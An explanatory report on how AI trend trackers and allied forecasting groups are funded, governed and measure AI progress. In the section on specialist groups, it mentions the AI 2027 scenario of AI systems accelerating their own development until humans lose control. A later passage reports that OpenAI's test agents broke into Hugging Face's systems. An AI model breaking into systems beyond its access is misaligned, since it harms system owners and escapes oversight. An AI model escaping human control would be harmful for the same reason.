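# Mainstream AI trend trackers: how the Stanford AI Index, the State of AI Report and the OECD's AI observatory measure, predict and influence

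## The trackers, who pays for them and the forecasting groups they are compared with

AI trend trackers are publications and websites that regularly report measurements of how artificial intelligence is developing, for readers in government, business, research and the press. Three have become standard references. Stanford University publishes the AI Index, a yearly report of about 400 pages that covers topics from research papers and test scores to investment, medicine, law and public opinion. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, publishes the State of AI Report, a yearly slide deck on mostly the same topics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs OECD.AI, a website with regularly updated charts and a database of national AI policies.

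Four other groups study the same subject but ask narrower questions. Epoch AI keeps databases of AI models and the computing power behind them. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts, and the AI Futures Project writes detailed accounts of where AI may lead. All four have roots in effective altruism (EA), through their founders, their early funding or both. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and it has funded much work on risks from AI. A group's roots in EA are weak evidence of what any given employee believes today.

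### Measurement, forecast and scenario

A measurement describes something that has already happened. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), reports 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024. Readers can dispute the definition of an incident or the method of collecting them, but the evidence that would settle the dispute already exists.

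A forecast is a statement about a future event, with or without a probability, that a reader can check by a certain date. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich predicted in *State of AI Report 2026*, which he edits, that within twelve months an AI agent would halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with no upgrade to the underlying model. He gave no probability (Benaich, 2026), so a year later a grader can only mark the prediction right, wrong or partly right. When a forecaster makes many predictions at 70%, a grader can also check whether about seven in ten of them came true.

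A scenario describes one possible future without claiming that it will happen, so it is not wrong merely because events turn out differently. Planners use scenarios to check, for example, whether a policy would work both if AI stalled and if it advanced rapidly.

Trackers often publish measurements that readers turn into forecasts without noticing. Benaich quotes an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a set of tasks on which people compare AI systems) has fallen 47% each quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 0.08, of what it was, which is roughly a thirteenfold fall. This is a measurement of the recent past. Saying that the same score will cost a thirteenth as much next autumn is a forecast, and it assumes that whatever drove prices down will continue to do so.

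### How the three trackers began

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford, which the Microsoft computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary Horvitz set up and endowed in 2014. AI100 convenes a panel of scholars every few years to assess the field. Its first report, in 2016, tried to predict how AI would affect city life by 2030. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), the study's organisers then decided they needed figures collected more continuously. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science, conceived the index and assembled a steering committee, and AI100 provided seed money.

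The first edition of the AI Index, published in November 2017, tracked at least 18 measures, including papers published, course enrolment, startups, job openings and media mentions, along with tests of how close machines had come to human performance in tasks such as recognising speech. Stanford compared its purpose to that of gross domestic product or a stock market index. Shoham complained that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI. He also admitted that the first edition was very US-centred.

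The ninth edition of the AI Index, edited by Sha Sajadieh, came out in April 2026. Stanford issued no edition dated 2020, moving from a December 2019 report to one in 2021. The nine chapters now include separate ones on science and medicine. Stanford developed the science chapter with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Stanford intends the report for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI (2025) counted 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September of that year.

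AI100 still produces its own reports. Both they and the AI Index carry Stanford's name, but their headlines can give readers very different pictures of the field. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a news article for The Next Web, summarised the panel's findings of November 2026 as being that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Seven months earlier, the first takeaway of the AI Index had been that AI capability "is not plateauing" and was accelerating. These statements are compatible, because the AI100 findings concern financial returns and the method of building ever larger systems, while the Index's takeaway concerns what the systems can do, which can improve by means other than size.

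Benaich started the State of AI Report in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, a fellow investor who co-wrote it until 2022 and later led the British government's AI taskforce. Benaich trained in cancer research and computational biology and has invested in AI companies since 2013. The first two editions appeared in June, and every later one in October. On a reference page on the report's website, Benaich claims that it is the longest continuous independent record of AI progress. The AI Index is some months older, so the claim depends on treating Stanford's missing 2020 edition as a break in its record. The same page lists Benaich as sole author since 2023, although Alex Chalmers, then at Air Street Capital, signed the 2024 edition with him. Chalmers had earlier advised large technology companies, startups and investors at the consultancy Milltown Partners.

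The slides cover research, industry, politics and safety, followed by predictions for the coming year. Since 2025 the report has also included a survey of people who work with AI, which had more than 1,200 respondents in its first round. Founders, researchers, investors and the journalists who cover them read the report as much as officials do.

Stanford tries to carry many of the same data series forward from one edition of the AI Index to the next, and adds new ones. Benaich and Chalmers (2024) describe their *State of AI Report* as a compilation of the most interesting things they have seen. Because an editor makes a new selection each year, the report can react quickly to a development that nobody thought to count beforehand, but the editor's judgement and interests also have far more influence on it.

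OECD.AI grew out of the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's members and several other countries adopted in May 2019. The principles were the first standard on AI agreed between governments, and they call for AI that is trustworthy and respects human rights and democratic values. Governments then needed help carrying them out and a way to see what others were doing, so the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU* describes a site that gathers policy research, data on AI and a database of initiatives from countries and other bodies. At the launch, the European Commission agreed to keep the information from its own monitoring project, AI Watch, consistent with the OECD's.

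The OECD's permanent staff run the observatory, with advice from a large network of outside experts. It has no named editor or annual edition, and many of its charts update as new data arrive from suppliers such as LinkedIn for jobs, GitHub for software and Preqin for investment. Its main audience is policymakers, and the site is organised to help them compare countries.

### Who pays for the AI Index

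In 2017 Stanford named the AI Index's funders as AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, the Chinese news app owned by ByteDance. The 2026 edition shows its "supporting partners" as logos, without amounts. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, an unofficial summary, lists the 2026 supporters as Google, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the technology services firm Infosys. The list is plausible, but the Open Philanthropy entry may come from an older list, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA-related work on AI, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

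Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a $78,000 grant in September 2021, made under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant was to support data collection, including data relevant to AI safety and ethics.

The institute that houses the index took in $36.2 million in the 2025 financial year. Gifts and other income made up 83.5%, endowment payouts about an eighth, and sponsored research 4%. Its accounts divide spending into research, operations, community and programmes, and fellows, with no separate line for the AI Index. Outsiders cannot work out from these figures what share of the index's budget comes from companies whose products it measures.

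Besides accepting donations from business, Stanford's institute runs an affiliate programme for companies and sells training to executives, including courses held for Accenture in Abu Dhabi and Singapore in 2025. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity among the companies the editors had briefed. Briefing a bank on published findings is a mild entanglement, less direct than taking money from OpenAI or Google would be, because the bank has little stake in which model ranks first.

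Stanford replies with a general assertion of independence. The 2026 introduction notes that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data, and presents the index as a neutral alternative. Some concrete protections support this assertion. On its *AI Index* page, Stanford HAI invites unrestricted gifts, which it can spend as it chooses. The 2026 report comes with its raw data and charts, so critics can redraw or dispute a figure. This protects against distorted charts better than missing ones, so any donor influence would be hardest to see in what the report leaves out.

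### Who decides what goes into it

Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair the eighteen-member 2026 steering committee. Most members work at universities, but five list a company among their affiliations: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). All but JPMorgan sell AI models or products built on them. The committee's role goes beyond advice, since the recommended citation names every member as an author of the report.

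Stanford seems to choose committee members as individuals rather than reserve seats for industry. Clark, Manyika and Lyons were all on the committee behind *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019). Clark then worked at OpenAI, Manyika at the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey, and Lyons at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together. They stayed on the committee as their employers changed, and over the years the industry has hired some of them.

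There is still a conflict of interest. An Anthropic co-founder is one of the report's authors, and the headline findings for 2026 include a comparison of American and Chinese models in which Anthropic's best model leads by 2.7%.

The report credits contributors by chapter. Clark is listed under none, and Manyika is listed under the economy and science chapters but not under technical performance, which scores developers' models. Niebles and Shoham are listed under technical performance. So the member from Anthropic seems to have had no direct part in scoring Anthropic's models, while members with ties to two smaller developers helped with that chapter. The list doesn't show who commented on drafts or argued in meetings for including one benchmark over another, but it is more than many industry reports disclose. Stanford also discloses that the authors used ChatGPT and Claude to help edit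 drafts.

### An investor as editor

Benaich's reference page explains the State of AI Report's independence as taking no sponsorship from any AI vendor or laboratory, and Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI* contrasts the report with vendor-sponsored studies. Air Street Capital produces the report and also buys stakes in AI companies, investing $500,000 to $10 million at a time.

Some of those companies build AI models. Air Street Press' *Air Street Capital*, a review of the firm's 2025, describes Air Street as one of the first investors in the coding-model developer poolside and as a co-investor in a $300 million funding round for the image-generator maker Black Forest Labs. Benaich's personal and earlier investments include Lambda and Crusoe, which supply computing power for AI. Crusoe's data centres underpin OpenAI's Stargate project. Shareholders gain for years if a company or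 a whole sector prospers, so the absence of sponsors, who pay only a fixed fee, does not remove the incentive that readers would worry about.

Benaich's main safeguard is disclosure. On a slide near the end of the 2024 edition, the authors declared that they invested in or advised companies whose work they cited, and pointed readers to the list on Air Street's website. Readers had to check for themselves which of the cited companies were on that list. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, said in its review of the 2025 edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest".

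The launch essay for 2026 discloses more of Benaich's interests, but not all of them. He argues that robotics is nearing a breakthrough and says he sees this through his investments in companies like Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. The essay then describes new systems from Wayve and Odyssey as evidence. He also identifies the protein design company Profluent as part of his portfolio. A few sentences later, he cites a drug candidate from Enveda among the signs that AI-assisted drug discovery is reaching late-stage trials. He does not mention a stake in Enveda, although the firm's review of 2025 lists it in his personal and earlier portfolio.

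The essay's weak point is its choice of companies. There are hundreds of robotics and biotech companies to choose from, and an editor naturally knows the ones he has invested in best and finds them interesting, which is presumably why he invested in them. His investments don't make the essay's claims false. What Wayve's simulator can do, for example, doesn't depend on who owns shares in Wayve.

Two other practices work against that pull. Outside reviewers read the slides before publication. There were twelve in 2024, although some also came from the industry. Joe Spisak, for example, was then working on the Llama models at Meta, and that edition discussed those models at length. Benaich also grades his own predictions in public every year, which the AI Index and the OECD do not do.

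### Governments as paymasters

Member countries provide most of the OECD's money. Each pays into a core budget according to a formula based mainly on the size of its economy, so the United States contributes the most. Governments, the European Union and foundations can also make voluntary contributions to particular projects. Germany's labour ministry, for example, has financed a programme on AI and work whose results feed into OECD.AI. Such earmarked money mostly affects which subjects the OECD studies.

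OECD.AI's core budget creates a different conflict of interest, because the governments whose AI policies it describes and compares also pay for it, approve its programme of work and supply much of the information about those policies. A ministry has much more reason to report a national strategy than to report that nobody carried it out.

The OECD can defend its statistics fairly well, because it draws on many outside suppliers instead of ministries and publishes notes on sources and methods so that others can check the figures. But the suppliers have their own interests. LinkedIn and GitHub, which provide data to both OECD.AI and the AI Index, belong to Microsoft. The OECD's policy database is harder to defend, because the people who know most about a national programme are usually the officials who run it.

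### The specialist groups

Epoch AI, founded in 2022 under the direction of Jaime Sevilla, describes itself as a research institute that studies the trajectory of AI. Its best-known product is a database of notable AI models, and it also runs benchmarks and estimates trends in computing power and cost. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, initially hosted it legally and administratively, and Open Philanthropy has been its main funder.

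Epoch AI has also had a conflict of interest with an AI company. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and mathematicians who had written problems complained that they had not known about it. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of problems withheld from OpenAI for independent checks.

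METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could carry out long or dangerous tasks without human help. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, built it up inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation that had received grants from Open Philanthropy. METR became independent in late 2023. It depends on donations, including a large award in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many philanthropists. METR works closely with the companies whose models it tests and needs their goodwill to get early access. As a safeguard, it takes no payment from them for evaluations, though it accepts free use of models and computing credits.

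The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate and more useful to decision-makers. Its founders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the poor record of expert predictions long before effective altruism (EA) began, and Josh Rosenberg, who earlier worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to EA's early history. Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder. The institute currently runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public what they expect from AI.

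The AI Futures Project is the smallest of the four and the most willing to commit to a specific scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He had earlier worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with EA roots. The project is funded by donations. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of AI systems speeding up their own development until humans either lose control or narrowly keep it. It is written as a scenario, but its authors backed it with quantitative forecasts and presented it as close to their best guess, so critics have treated its dates as predictions.

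Sceptics can reasonably object that a movement worried about catastrophe has paid all four groups to research how soon it may come. People choose to work on what already alarms them, and a group that depends on one or two large donors will think about what those donors find important. But the results do not always suit the donors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first large tournament, held in 2022, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. The institute made that contrast a central finding, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to raise alarm.

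### Where the line blurs

The trackers and the forecasting groups have different origins, but the trackers now draw on the groups' data and researchers. Epoch AI helped supply data for the 2026 AI Index. Benaich uses Epoch AI's cost estimates and its count of open mathematical problems solved with AI, and reports METR's findings on an incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Connacher Murphy and Nadja Flechner, who have both worked on LEAP for the Forecasting Research Institute, contributed to the AI Index's chapter on public opinion. Such links predate these groups. In 2019, three years before Epoch AI existed, the AI Index team thanked two people from Metaculus, a forecasting website popular with effective altruists.

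If the AI Index and the State of AI Report agree with Epoch AI about a trend, all three may be publishing the same estimate.

The AI Index has also taken EA-linked funding, through a 2021 grant from Open Philanthropy, though at $78,000 the grant was too small to make it an EA project. OpenAI, meanwhile, paid an EA-rooted group for FrontierMath. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in Anthropic. He has since moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reduce the conflict of interest, but for some years the main funder of independent research on AI trends owned part of a company whose models the researchers were measuring, a position fairly similar to Benaich's.

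Individuals are even harder to sort. Jack Clark has been on the AI Index committee since it began. He also co-founded Anthropic, whose first large backers came from EA circles, and helped lead an OECD expert group on classifying AI systems. The 2026 AI Index lists his affiliation as "Anthropic, OECD". In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work as fully as possible. Many effective altruists were dismayed that people trained in their own institutions were trying to speed up AI.

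## Counting models, papers, patents and investment

Institutions in the United States released 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 8 from South Korea, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI. Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong had one each. Stanford takes these figures from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, which it cautions is not a census of AI models. The count therefore depends heavily on Epoch AI's definition of a notable model, and on the date Stanford copies the list.

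### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's full database is much larger, with 3,545 models in June 2026. To get in, a model needs only reliable documentation, a component that learns, and an actual training run. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out these rules, staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- other researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times;
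- it cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people use it each month;
- it was the best existing model at a task of genuine interest, usually judged by a benchmark score;
- it has equivalent historical significance;
- staff consider it at least as notable as models that pass the other tests.

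The cost threshold rises over time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, 1% of which is $1.9 million. On that estimate, a model that cost $1.5 million would have met the threshold before Gemini Ultra appeared but not afterwards.

The definition has also changed. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost test. The dataset's public page still lists 1,000, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the switch to 5,000.

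Both changes favour companies over universities. A higher citation threshold removes mostly academic papers, and a cost test adds expensive models that few researchers have cited. The changes affect one of the Index's headline findings, that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025 (93 of 102, with two from academia alone). In Stanford's first count of 2023 models, industry had 51 of 89 and academia 15. The new definition probably explains some of that shift but not most of it, since few universities can pay for the computing power that a leading model now needs.

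The list also seems to undercount Chinese models. When Epoch AI studied the computing power behind them in early 2025, it used its full database instead of only the notable models, because models from China had been less likely to qualify as notable.

A few companies account for much of each country's total. OpenAI released 20 of the notable models of 2025, about a third of the American total, and LG released half of South Korea's eight. Epoch AI prefers to list only the version of a model family that used the most computing power, but it may add others that are notable in their own right. A company that releases five widely used versions in a year can therefore add more to its country's count than one that releases a single, much larger model.

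### Assigning models to countries

Stanford HAI counts a model for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model whose paper has authors in Beijing and Boston counts once for China and once for the United States. The totals for the eight places in the 2026 chart add up to 107, but there were only 102 models, so at least five of the entries are duplicates. This hardly matters for the United States, but a single co-author could account for the entire total of a country with only one model.

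Britain's total of one is odd under this rule. Google released 14 notable models in 2025, and Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Counting every model with a London-based author would surely raise Britain's total. Presumably most of these models were counted as American because Google is an American company.

### Estimating what developers do not disclose

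For each model, Epoch AI also tries to record the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, so Epoch AI often has to estimate the compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for doing this.

If the developer has revealed how many chips it used and for how long, Epoch AI multiplies the chip time by the chip's top speed, and then by the share of that speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30–50%. OpenAI, for example, reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of top speed, that gives:

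2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when it knows the size of the model and of its training data, because it then doesn't have to guess how hard the chips were working. For most language models, the formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those.

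When Epoch AI knows too little for either calculation, it estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's scores. It did this for 11 models in its study of China, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method assumes that the undisclosed model is about as efficient as the others. If its developer had found a better way to train, the model would score higher for the same compute, and Epoch AI would overestimate the compute. Epoch AI tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the argument would be circular.

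Each estimate has a confidence label that represents a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31, so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, is speculative. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a speculative figure could be off by about two years' growth.

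This is precise enough to show that training compute has risen by many orders of magnitude since 2010, but often not precise enough to rank two rival models from the same year. Stanford therefore warns that it cannot fully substantiate its finding that American models use more compute than Chinese ones.

### How the count changes after publication

Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years to its list, so the latest year's count looks low in every edition of Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI runs an automated search each week and aims to add major models within about two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Others qualify only later, once enough researchers have cited them. Stanford copied the list for its 2026 edition on 22 April 2026, which gave Epoch AI less than four months to find models from the end of 2025 and more than fifteen to find those from the end of 2024.

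The revisions have been large. Stanford HAI's 2024 edition counted 89 notable models from 2023. In the 2026 edition, the total for 2023 is at least 119, a third more. The total for 2024 grew faster, from about 60 in the 2025 edition to at least 98 in the 2026 edition. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) gives the 2025 edition's figures as 40 models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe, and a handful from elsewhere make up the rest.

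| Year of release | Total when first published | Total in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | at least 119 |
| 2024 | about 60 | at least 98 |
| 2025 | 102 | 102 |

The 2026 totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a chart that sorts models by how their developers released them, for example with open weights or only through a paid interface. They are minimums because the chart omits any model that Epoch AI has not sorted.

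The 2025 edition also reported a fall. Bett (2025), in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*, relays its finding that the United States, China, the EU and Britain all released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023. But Stanford's previous edition had credited China with 15 models for 2023, the same number that the 2025 edition gave for 2024. If China's count fell, Stanford must have raised the 2023 figure between editions.

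The totals first published for 2023 and 2024 show a fall of about a third, but the revised totals in the 2026 edition show a fall of about 18%.

The 2026 edition reports that the number of models fell again from 2024 to 2025 in all major regions. The chart of release types appears to contradict this, since its totals rise from 98 to 102. The overall number can have fallen only if Epoch AI left at least five models from 2024 without a release type, which is possible.

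The regional claim can be true only if the revisions were much larger. If the United States and China fell to 59 and 35, they must have had at least 60 and 36 in 2024, but Stanford originally gave them 40 and 15. Either Stanford more than doubled its 2024 figure for China within a year, or the statement about a fall is wrong. The statement may be left over from the previous edition, since Bett has a very similar sentence about that edition.

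Even if the 2024 total is slightly above 102, late entry could easily explain the fall. If the 2025 total grows by just a tenth, much less than the earlier totals did, it will reach 112. It may well grow less than they did, because some of their growth probably came from a one-off drive that Epoch AI planned in autumn 2023 to add 1,000 models, and because Epoch AI's weekly search should catch new models sooner. But there is no good evidence yet that developers released fewer notable models in 2025.

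### Papers

Stanford's count of research papers covers far more items, and a program sorts them. Stanford HAI starts from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and runs each computer science paper's title and abstract through the CSO Classifier. CSO stands for Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics and the links between them. The classifier looks for exact matches with topic names, then for words with related meanings. Finally, it removes topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to.

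The result for 2024 is about 258,000 English-language AI papers, up from 102,000 in 2013. That is 40.9% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex, which suggests a broad definition of AI. The definition includes long-established fields such as pattern recognition as well as generative AI.

Stanford adopted OpenAlex in 2025. The 2024 edition had used data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also included papers in Chinese. CSET counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2022. Comparing the two editions would suggest that AI research grew by 6% in two years, but OpenAlex's figures show that much growth in 2024 alone. The totals are similar, but their breakdowns are very different. CSET counted about 233,000 journal articles for 2022 and OpenAlex counted 124,000 for 2024, although journal output did not halve in between.

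A bigger problem for comparisons between countries is that OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the AI papers of 2024. It listed 17.8% of the papers under China, 11.1% under Europe, 7.6% under India and 7.3% under the United States. If the papers with no country come from the same places as the rest, the true shares are about 29% for China and 12% for the United States. China leads either way, even without its Chinese-language papers.

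The trend is less certain. Stanford reports that the American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the share of papers with no country listed jumped in the same year, so some of the fall may be due to American papers with missing addresses. Among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, for which missing addresses should matter less, 46 had an American author and 41 a Chinese one.

### Patents

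To count patents, Stanford HAI searches PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, using keywords and the classification codes that patent offices assign to inventions. The search picks up many inventions that use AI as well as advances in AI itself. Stanford's examples include a system for sharing out computing resources, software that maps natural hazards and a headset display.

It found 131,121 AI patents granted in 2024, of which China had 74.2% and the United States 12.1%. The text puts the US total at 15,290, but the chart puts it at 15,920. Only the chart's figure fits the 12.1% share, so two digits in the text's figure seem to have been swapped.

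Stanford has also changed its source for patents, which probably explains most of the apparent growth. The 2024 edition used CSET's data and reported 62,264 patents granted in 2022. The new figure, for 2024, is about twice that. In PATSTAT, the number rose only 8.2% between 2023 and 2024, so a real doubling would have required a rise of about 95% in 2023.

Counting grants gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major invention, so Stanford also looks at how often later patents cite earlier ones. For this count, it groups filings for the same invention in different countries into one family. American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents and Chinese ones 29.8%. Stanford contrasts the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of grants, as a sign of influence. The comparison favors the United States because the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024,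 while the 12.1% is for 2024 alone. The American share of grants was as high as 42.8% in 2015, and older patents have had longer to collect citations.

Stanford has better evidence in a chart that tracks each patent for ten years after publication. By the end of that period, 19% of American patents still had no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. The gap cannot be due to the patents' age, but it might be due to citation habits. American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

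### Private investment and venture capital

The Index's most lopsided comparison is of private investment in AI, which Stanford HAI puts at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from the data company Quid, which holds profiles of more than 8 million companies, mostly from the commercial databases Capital IQ and Crunchbase. Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", then keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million over the past ten years.

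This method classifies companies, not their spending. If a delivery firm calls itself AI-powered and raises $100 million, the whole amount counts as AI investment, even if most of it pays for vans. Investment in a manufacturer that uses machine learning heavily but doesn't advertise it is left out. And because Quid searches current descriptions, a firm that recently rebranded itself as an AI company could add its earlier funding to the figures for past years.

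The $1.5 million floor has little effect on the investment total. A thousand companies just below it would together have raised at most $1.5 billion over a decade, about half a percent of American investment in 2025 alone. The floor affects counts of companies more, such as Stanford's figure of 1,953 newly funded American AI firms. The total also excludes deals whose size the parties did not disclose, and these could be of any size.

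Stanford warns that the figure for China probably understates total spending because of government guidance funds. Chinese national and local authorities use these funds to put public money into industries they want to promote, often alongside private investors. Quid's data include some stakes held by governments, so part of this money may already be in the $12.4 billion, but it is hard to tell how much.

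The investment figures also leave out companies' own budgets. Alibaba released 11 of China's 35 notable models, and it can pay for them from its other businesses' profits. Google can do the same, but OpenAI and Anthropic raise far more from investors than any Chinese developer does. So the ratio of 23 to 1 partly reflects differences in how companies in the two countries pay for AI.

These gaps are unlikely to reverse the order. If China's true figure were ten times higher, the United States would still be ahead by more than two to one, even without adding the budgets of Google, Microsoft or Meta.

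The OECD reports venture capital, using data from Preqin, another commercial supplier. Venture capital is a narrower category than Stanford's private investment, which covers minority stakes and sales of new shares or debt to selected investors. A loan to a company building data centres, for example, could count in Stanford's figure but not in the OECD's. The OECD's figure for the same country and year should therefore usually be lower, even if both are correct. The OECD also compares venture capital for AI with all venture capital since 2012, so readers can tell whether investors moved money into AI or simply invested more in everything. Neither measure includes grants, subsidised electricity or state-built computing centres, so the OECD's figures do not solve the problem with China.

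On some other subjects, OECD.AI's live charts and the AI Index share suppliers. Besides LinkedIn and GitHub, both use OpenAlex for papers (the OECD adds Elsevier's Scopus) and Hugging Face for openly shared models and datasets. The OECD also draws on:

- Event Registry for news;
- Studyportals for university courses;
- Google Trends for searches;
- Stack Overflow for data on programmers;
- OpenRouter for how much people use each model;
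- AIKoD and Artificial Analysis for information about models;
- Oxford Innovation for computing capacity.

Counts based on data from the same supplier can still differ. Stanford used to locate Chinese GitHub users by their internet addresses, but it now relies on what they write in their profiles because so many of them use virtual private networks, which disguise their location. Neither method captures developers who use Chinese alternatives such as Gitee.

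### Training emissions

Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about as much as 1,150 cars emit over their lifetimes, using Stanford's figure of 63 tons per car. Such estimates multiply the electricity used in training by the emissions per unit of electricity, and developers rarely publish either number.

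Electricity use depends on the number of chips, how long they run and how much power each needs, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. To estimate a training run's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the servers around them and, for 2025, by another 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An H100 chip rated at 700 watts therefore counts as nearly 1,400 watts. Stanford's separate estimate of the world's AI data centre capacity uses a multiplier of about 2.5, which would put the same chip at about 1,750 watts.

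When Stanford lacks data for the exact chip a developer used, it substitutes a similar one. If it substituted a 400-watt A100 for a 700-watt H100 and the running time stayed the same, the estimate would be 43% too low.

Another model in Stanford's chart, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, provides a rough check on the Grok 4 estimate. Training it emitted 8,930 tons, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 13 times as many. At the same emissions per operation, Grok 4 would have emitted about 117,000 tons, 60% more than Stanford's estimate. More efficient chips, cleaner electricity, a substituted chip or an error in the compute estimate could account for the difference. Stanford's figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but its last three digits are meaningless.

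## Measuring what AI systems can do

Stanford HAI, Benaich, the OECD and the specialist groups all use test results, often the same ones, to judge how good AI systems are, but they present them differently. Stanford reports them as a percentage of human performance, and Benaich uses them to describe which companies lead. The OECD converts them into a level from one to five, METR into a length of time, and Epoch AI into a score on a scale with no upper limit.

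### Scores as a share of human performance

Stanford HAI collects benchmark scores from public leaderboards and from developers' own papers, blog posts and product launches. For the AI Index's main chart of AI performance, it takes the best score on each benchmark each year and divides it by the score that people get:

share of human baseline = best model's score ÷ people's score × 100

OSWorld, for example, consists of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as editing files or moving information between applications. Computer science students complete 72.35% of them. The best model in the 2026 edition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 66.3%, or about 92% of the students' rate.

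Showing scores as a percentage of a human baseline puts easy and hard tests on one chart, but 100% means something different on each. On OSWorld it means matching computer science students, while on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, it means matching the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. A perfect score would be 138% of the baseline on OSWorld but only 113% on MMMU, so a line that flattens just above 100% may be flattening because scores are near the test's maximum.

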